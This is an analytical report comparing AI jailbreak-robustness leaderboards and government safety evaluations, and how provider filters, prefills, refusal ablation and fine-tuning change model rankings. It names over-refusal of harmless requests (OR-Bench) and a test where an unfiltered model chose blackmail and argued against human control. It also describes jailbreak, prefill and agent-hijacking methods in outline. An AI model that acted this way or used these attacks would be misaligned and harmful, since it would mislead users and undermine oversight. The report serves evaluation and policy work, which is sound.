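Deniz and colleagues gave the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B a jailbreak robustness score of 99.46 and "Claude-4.5" a score of 98.46. According to the paper's appendix, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Several other closed models are also smaller or faster versions, including GPT-5 mini (listed as "GPT-5") and Grok 4 Fast (listed as "Grok 4"). The result therefore doesn't show that an open model beat these companies' flagship models.

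The score is the average of three tests on requests from one public set, and a higher score means a more robust model. The first test uses fixed jailbreaks, and the second hides the request in a code or cipher. In the third, PAIR, a second model rewrites the request until it works. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks of this kind.

| Model | PAIR | Fixed jailbreaks | Ciphers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
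| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.00 | 99.72 | 99.65 | 99.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.00 | 99.79 | 98.72 | 98.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.00 | 99.52 | 99.88 | 98.46 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.00 | 99.79 | 87.98 | 91.92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.00 | 98.82 | 96.80 | 90.21 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 23.00 | 96.77 | 99.72 | 73.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.11 | 83.13 | 61.13 | 51.79 |

Nearly all of Qwen's lead over Claude comes from PAIR. The PAIR scores are almost all whole numbers, which suggests the test used about 100 requests per model. If so, the gap is three requests, or about 1.4 standard errors, and the two models are statistically tied. PAIR also separates models that score similarly on the other tests. Grok 4 Fast was within three points of Claude on fixed jailbreaks and on ciphers, but 73 points behind on PAIR.

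Qwen's high score may come partly from refusing too much. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look sensitive, Qwen3.5-27B answered 43% and Claude Haiku answered 81%. Qwen did better than Claude on the other three tests of this kind, so their averages are close. Across all the models, those that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to refuse more harmless requests (the correlation between jailbreak robustness and willingness to answer harmless requests was −0.39).

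The score of an open-weight model is also incomplete, because people who download the model can do more than chat with it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B also scored slightly higher than Claude Haiku, but the workshop paper described earlier found that it gave substantially more harmful answers after refusal ablation, or when given a malicious system message with a prefill. This suggests that Qwen's near-perfect chat score would not hold up under tampering, but it doesn't show that Qwen would then rank below Claude. The tampering results are for the 9-billion-parameter model, not the 27-billion-parameter one at the top of the list. The two studies also used different requests and judges, and nobody outside Anthropic can edit Claude's weights, so there is no comparable score for Claude.

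Testers may still be able to compare Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen using the same prefills, because Haiku 4.5 is older than the Claude versions that Agno lists as rejecting them. The results would also reflect the effect of any filters Anthropic uses.

Among open models, GPT-OSS 120B scored 40 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 in aiXamine, but this lead disappeared in the prefill study by Struppek and colleagues. The attack success rates with all strategies were 100% for GPT-OSS and 99.4% for DeepSeek-R1. The two studies may have used different releases of DeepSeek-R1, but both rates are so close to 100% that this hardly matters.

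Jailbreak robustness is only one of nine parts of aiXamine's overall score, which also includes privacy, bias and factual accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B came ninth overall, well behind Claude Haiku. Deniz and colleagues recalculated the overall ranking with weights for six kinds of user, such as a hospital or a coding assistant. On average, switching from one set of weights to another reversed the order of 27% of pairs among the top 15 models. Switching from single prompts to conversations caused about as much reordering in Cisco's study, but here the attacks and the attacker's access stayed the same.

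### Filters on one side of a list

The Safety Index, published on 1 December 2026, combines five tests, one of which applies common adversarial techniques to harmful requests. Artificial Analysis limits it to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. A model that refused everything would be useless, so the score also rewards answers to harmless requests:

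score = w × refusal rate on harmful requests + (1 − w) × answer rate on harmless requests

The weight w is more than one half, so refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones. Suppose w is 0.7. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 90.5. A model that refuses 90% and answers 98% scores 92.4 and ranks higher, although it answers harmful requests twice as often. A model's position in the Index therefore reflects both its robustness and how often it answers harmless requests.

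Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services and runs open ones locally without safety classifiers. It says that this simulates how a motivated attacker could use each model. There is a good case for this approach, because someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't have to run a classifier, while a customer of a closed model can't switch one off. Adding classifiers to the open models would make them look safer than they are in the hands of the people most likely to misuse them. Removing classifiers from the closed models, if their makers allowed it, would test a version that no ordinary attacker can reach.

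But the list then compares a model plus a filter with a model alone. If a closed model ranks above an open one, the reason could be better training, the filter or both. News about such rankings can be ambiguous in the same way. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in a new tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. A policymaker might reasonably conclude that open releases carry more risk, but not that their developers put less effort into refusal training.

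Someone who runs a model locally can prefill its answers or edit its weights as well as send it messages. A test that only sends messages to a local copy would make open models look more robust than they are against a motivated attacker. It could also make them look less robust than they are when customers use them through a hosted service that adds its own filter.

Artificial Analysis's choice is sensible for comparing how easily someone could misuse two products through messages. But it is a poor basis for choosing a model to build on, since a company that runs an open model can add its own filter. Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate ranking of open-weight models, which avoids the problem because none of them has a filter. For the mixed list, the best remedy is to report the API's refusals separately from the model's, as the launch article does.

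### One model with and without its provider's filter

The size of the filter effect is easiest to see when the same model is tested with and without a filter. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, came close to this with Kimi K3, the open-weight predecessor of K3.1 Pro. He tested it through Moonshot's own filtered service and through another company that ran the official weights without a filter.

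| Measure | Moonshot's service | Weights without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Tried to persuade users on topics that undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Tried to persuade users on plainly harmful topics | 0% | 58% |
| Chose blackmail in a simulated workplace | 4% | 22–26% |

Without the filter, the share of unsafe requests that the system did not refuse was nearly seven times as high. The 11.5-point difference is enough to change a model's place on many leaderboards. In the formula above, it would correspond to a filter that stops about 85% of the requests the model would otherwise answer.

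That estimate is too simple because Agarwal also changed the reasoning setting, which was on in Moonshot's service and off in the test without a filter. Either change could account for the differences in persuasion and blackmail. The evidence that the filter caused refusals of harmless requests is stronger. Most of these requests got an empty reply, as did 93% of a set of biology questions, and a filter is much more likely to cause empty replies than the model's reasoning. To isolate the filter's effect, testers would have to keep the reasoning setting the same and send the same jailbreaks with and without the filter.

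Filters can also distort rankings of models by dangerous knowledge. Agarwal gave several models the 1,273 biology questions from WMDP. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 26.4% correctly, about the same as guessing, compared with 85.0% for GPT-4o and 86.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But a filter had blocked 757 of Claude's questions, and Claude answered 65.1% of the rest correctly. The blocked questions may have been harder or easier than the others, so 65.1% is not a reliable estimate of Claude's knowledge either, but it does show that the 26.4% score is a poor measure of what the weights contain.

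### Comparing open models with one another

Leaving out closed models solves the filter problem, but a leaderboard can still be limited to one access level. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, published a leaderboard of 15 open-weight models on 3 December 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, mostly about cyber attacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each model tools in an isolated environment, ran every request five times and used other models to judge whether the tested model had helped.

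Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small was the most robust, complying in 3.6% of runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash came last with 44.2%. Counting a request as successful if any of its five runs worked raised the average success rate from about 15% to 28.8%.

Models went on to comply in 26.9% of runs when they began by using a tool, but in only 2.1% when they began with text. The first step may not be the cause, since easier requests may lead to both an immediate action and a harmful result. Still, the pattern fits the earlier approximation, in which a chat score depends partly on how often a model starts to comply.

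Kimi's second place offers little reassurance about its downloaded weights, since a prefill made the same model comply with up to 99.4% of requests in FAR.AI's test. If the same attack worked as well on Arena's requests, the 13 models below Kimi would either roughly tie with it or prove more robust, because no model can comply with many more requests than that. Confirming this would require running prefills on Arena's own test, since FAR.AI's requests concerned weapons and cyber attacks and did not involve tools.

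Arena plans to test closed models by the same method. The results would then also reflect the providers' filters, as in the Safety Index, so a gap between an open and a closed model could come from the models themselves or from the filters.

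## System cards and government evaluations

Developers and governments also compare models, and their comparisons can have direct consequences. OpenAI based its decision to release the open-weight model gpt-oss partly on one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates models for the government. NIST says CAISI has also agreed to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI.

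Developers usually report their own tests in a system card or model card published with the model. For open-weight models, these tests have often covered only chat access, as with Meta's Llama 3. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cite Google's Gemma as another example in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, because its developers estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Some developers report less. Z.ai published no results on safeguards, cyber ability or agent security for GLM-5.2, its June 2026 model, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

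### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a much stronger attacker could do with it. Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the 120-billion-parameter version with OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

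The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyber attacks. The study therefore measured how much the model could help an attacker once its refusals were gone. Prefill and refusal ablation mainly remove refusals, so the ranking reversals found under those attacks matter much less to such a result.

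Fine-tuning made a large difference on some biology tests. The released model scored zero on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the approximate expert score of 20%, but it was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The table compares the fine-tuned model with a no-refusals version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

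| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Questions on creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model scored, on average, about the same as o3 and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

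The cyber training slightly improved the fine-tuned model's results on professional-level hacking challenges, but the gain was within measurement error. In five simulated networks, neither the gpt-oss models nor o3 succeeded without hints. One reason the training helped so little is that gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither method gained more than four points.

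Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, without substantially advancing them. They did not fine-tune the other open models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates the worst case for those models. This does not weaken their conclusion, because fine-tuning those models could only raise the best result an attacker could get from them, which would make gpt-oss's contribution smaller.

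The same asymmetry would undermine a claim that gpt-oss was the most capable open model in biology after fine-tuning. It led DeepSeek by at most about five points on the SecureBio tests, and a similar gain from fine-tuning DeepSeek would have erased that lead. The study is much better evidence for a decision about releasing gpt-oss than for a ranking of models.

The test was also not a true worst case, because the researchers did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its initial training data. They note that doing so might have raised its scores further. OpenAI had also roughly halved some other biology data, but this seems to have offered little protection, since gpt-oss still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

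The larger weakness is judging a release by how much it adds to existing models, because small increases add up. If each new open model is four points more capable than the last, each developer can reasonably call the increase small, but after five releases attackers have access to a model that is 20 points more capable. Wallace and colleagues make this point and recommend considering absolute risk as well. On absolute risk, they reported that the fine-tuned model was generally below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

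### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot also used a relative standard when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to AsiaOne, the company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It therefore reduced the model's capabilities. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* found that a prefill raised the model's compliance to as much as 99.4%, so refusals alone offer little protection.

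In the announcement, which Andreas Maier summarised in a newsletter, Moonshot AI traced the model's growing hacking ability to security-related text in a middle stage of training and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both but kept general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own choosing on the target.

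*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for four models. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, which suggests the test had 21 tasks. The last column is calculated on that assumption.

| Model | Tasks solved | Probable number out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
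| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

If the test did have 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer after the data was removed. The standard error of that gap is about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the gap. A paired test would not help, because even if the two versions differed on only those two tasks, one version would do better on both half the time by chance. The comparison is a good idea, and few developers publish one like it, but it is weak evidence that the removal reduced hacking ability at all.

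The gap between K3.1 Pro and its predecessor, Kimi K3, is much clearer. The released K3.1 Pro solved probably ten more tasks than Kimi K3, a difference of more than three standard errors. Moonshot can say that it cut the model's hacking ability compared with a version it did not release, but K3.1 Pro is still far more capable of hacking than Kimi K3, which people can already download.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the missing ability. An attacker would probably not have to start from nothing, because Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, and whatever K3 had learned about security may still be in the weights. On Moonshot's figures, restoring exactly the ability Moonshot removed would let the model solve two more tasks, though training aimed at hacking could add more.

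A gain of two tasks was enough to move K3.1 Pro past DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the best open competitor in the table. K3.1 Pro was one task behind as released, and the version with the security data was one task ahead. Both gaps are well within measurement error, and an attacker could fine-tune DeepSeek's model too, so this would not count as a real reversal.

Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A test of this size can hardly show that their lead would survive tampering, because even a closed model that solved every task would be only two tasks ahead of the version with the security data. A harder test would leave more room to measure the lead. Moonshot or an outside group could test how durable the cut is by fine-tuning the released weights on security data and measuring how much training it takes to match the version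 that never lost that data. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar for biology.

### What governments ran, and how

Government evaluations often compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek is an exception because one of its American models, gpt-oss, was open. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). Ticong (2025) writes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the models from local weights. CAISI could have done this only with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since the weights of the other three are not public.

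In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but used the American models through cloud services. It had also run its own copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights, so they presumably used a hosted version. They say the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

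The table shows the differences between these set-ups. "Filters" here stands for what CAISI calls system-level safeguards.

| Evaluation | Chinese models | Closed American models | Open American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Weights | Providers' services | gpt-oss |
| GLM-5.2, ability tests | Weights | Cloud services, filters off | None listed |
| GLM-5.2, safeguard tests | Weights, no filters | Cloud services, filters on | None |
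| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Probably a hosted version | Filters off | None listed |

Evaluators have good reason to switch the filters off when testing a model's ability and to leave them on when testing what the public can get from a product. But the two kinds of result describe different systems, and readers could easily combine them as if they described one.

### DeepSeek and the American models

In the best-known result of the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A gap this large would be clear with only ten requests. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

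This gap would matter little to an attacker who downloads gpt-oss. In the prefill study by Struppek and colleagues, both gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1 failed on nearly every request, so the American model lost its advantage. By contrast, attackers cannot directly edit GPT-5 or Opus 4 as long as their weights stay private. At that level of access, whether a model is open or closed matters more than which country it comes from.

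NIST gives a single figure of 8% for the American models, which does not show how close gpt-oss came to the closed ones. Ticong reports that American models complied in 5% to 12% of cases. If that range covers all four American models, gpt-oss was far more robust than DeepSeek through chat. Its training must account for much of that robustness, because a model run from its weights has no provider's filter.

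The evaluation's other security finding depends much less on the attacker's access. CAISI tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, against hijacking. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, to make it work against its user. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on the leading American models.

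A hijacker normally cannot prefill the agent's answer or edit its weights, because the company that runs the agent controls both. A company choosing a model for an email assistant can therefore use the hijacking result even if the jailbreak ranking no longer holds when attackers can tamper with the model. It would still need current figures. In CAISI's 2026 tests, the best of 31 public hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, although attacks that an automated system developed for each model did better.

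### GLM-5.2 under prompts alone

CAISI's safeguard tests compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus. The Chinese models were all open and ran without filters, while the American models were all closed and ran with their public filters on. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. Training and filters may both have contributed to this difference, as in the mixed leaderboards, and neither can be separated from country of origin.

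CAISI had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off, which it used to measure ability. It could have sent those versions the same biology questions and jailbreaks to find out how much protection came from the models' training rather than the filters. The results would also have better indicated what a thief could do with stolen weights, at least before tampering with them.

The comparison among the Chinese models does not have this problem, since none of them had a filter. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the others, and CAISI describes it as "potentially more robust" against jailbreaks and hijacking. This ranking is for chat access, and prefills or direct edits could reverse it. CAISI says it tested no copies with their refusals removed, and calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models.

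In the cyber tests, GLM-5.2's safeguards could fail without any additional access. CAISI sent each model 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so counting compliance alone could have overstated their effect. But the model never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing working exploits and had no openly malicious purpose.

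A set of 30 requests is also small for ranking models. If two models have rates near 50%, the rates must differ by around 26 percentage points for the gap to be clear. Even if the rates are near zero, a difference of one or two requests is not enough to rank them.

Differences in ability and in safeguards can pull in opposite directions. ExploitBench, the source of the ten tasks, measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. With filters off, Opus 4.8 reached 38.1% of the possible milestones and GLM-5.2 reached 21.4%. Suppose that the public version of Opus 4.8 blocks a share f of such attempts and otherwise works equally well. An attacker would then get roughly

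38.1% × (1 − f)

from Opus, which is less than GLM-5.2 offers once f exceeds about 44%. The less capable model can therefore be the more useful one to an attacker. If someone stole Opus's weights, f would fall to zero and the order would reverse.

The closed models' lead in ability may not last long either. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, on the institute's narrow cyber tasks, and CAISI reached the same conclusion from its own tests. A filter on a closed model cannot keep a capability from attackers for long if an unfiltered open model soon has it too.

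### Kimi K3 before its weights were out

In their joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. They mention no jailbreak, so ordinary task instructions seem to have been enough. Anyone who holds the weights can give the same instructions, so a safeguard that fails this way under chat access also fails in downloaded copies. Success under chat access, however, does not show that a safeguard would hold against someone with the weights.

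The other findings were about ability, and the leading American models did better on every test:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to run any chosen code | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

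These scores describe the model as Moonshot served it in July, and further training can raise them. The best available evidence of how much is Moonshot's work on K3.1 Pro, which started from K3 and raised the share of tasks solved on Moonshot's exploit test from 33.3% to 81.0%, even with the security data removed. But few attackers have Moonshot's resources, and OpenAI gained almost nothing from its cyber training of gpt-oss, which used only 264 challenges. An evaluation of released weights can therefore underestimate an attacker by a little or a lot, depending heavily on how much training the attacker can do.

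### The access that evaluators get

Both government teams had access to closed models with the filters off, which ordinary customers cannot get. The American centre depends on developers' cooperation for such access. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, lists voluntary agreements with developers among the centre's tasks. Access without filters still leaves the model's refusal training in place. To test how robust a closed model would be if stolen, evaluators would also need to fine-tune it or edit its weights, or have the developer do so under their supervision.

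NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. The results of such studies also depend on the participants' access. A study measures the uplift from the product with its safeguards working if participants use a model that refuses, and the uplift the weights could provide after tampering if they use a copy without refusals.

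### A claim rewritten

NIST summarised the 2025 jailbreak result in the sentence "DeepSeek models are far more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks than U.S. models." The sentence is true of the test, but a reader could take it to cover any attacker and any American model. A more careful version would be longer:

DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests sent through chat with one common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The DeepSeek model ran from its weights without an external filter, while the closed American models ran on their providers' services, where filters may have blocked some requests. The gap is too large to be chance, but a stronger jailbreak might narrow it. The American figure combines the open-weight gpt-oss with the closed models, so it cannot be used to compare them. The result does not extend to attackers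 who can prefill a model's answers or change its weights. In a separate study, prefill attacks succeeded on nearly every request against both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss.
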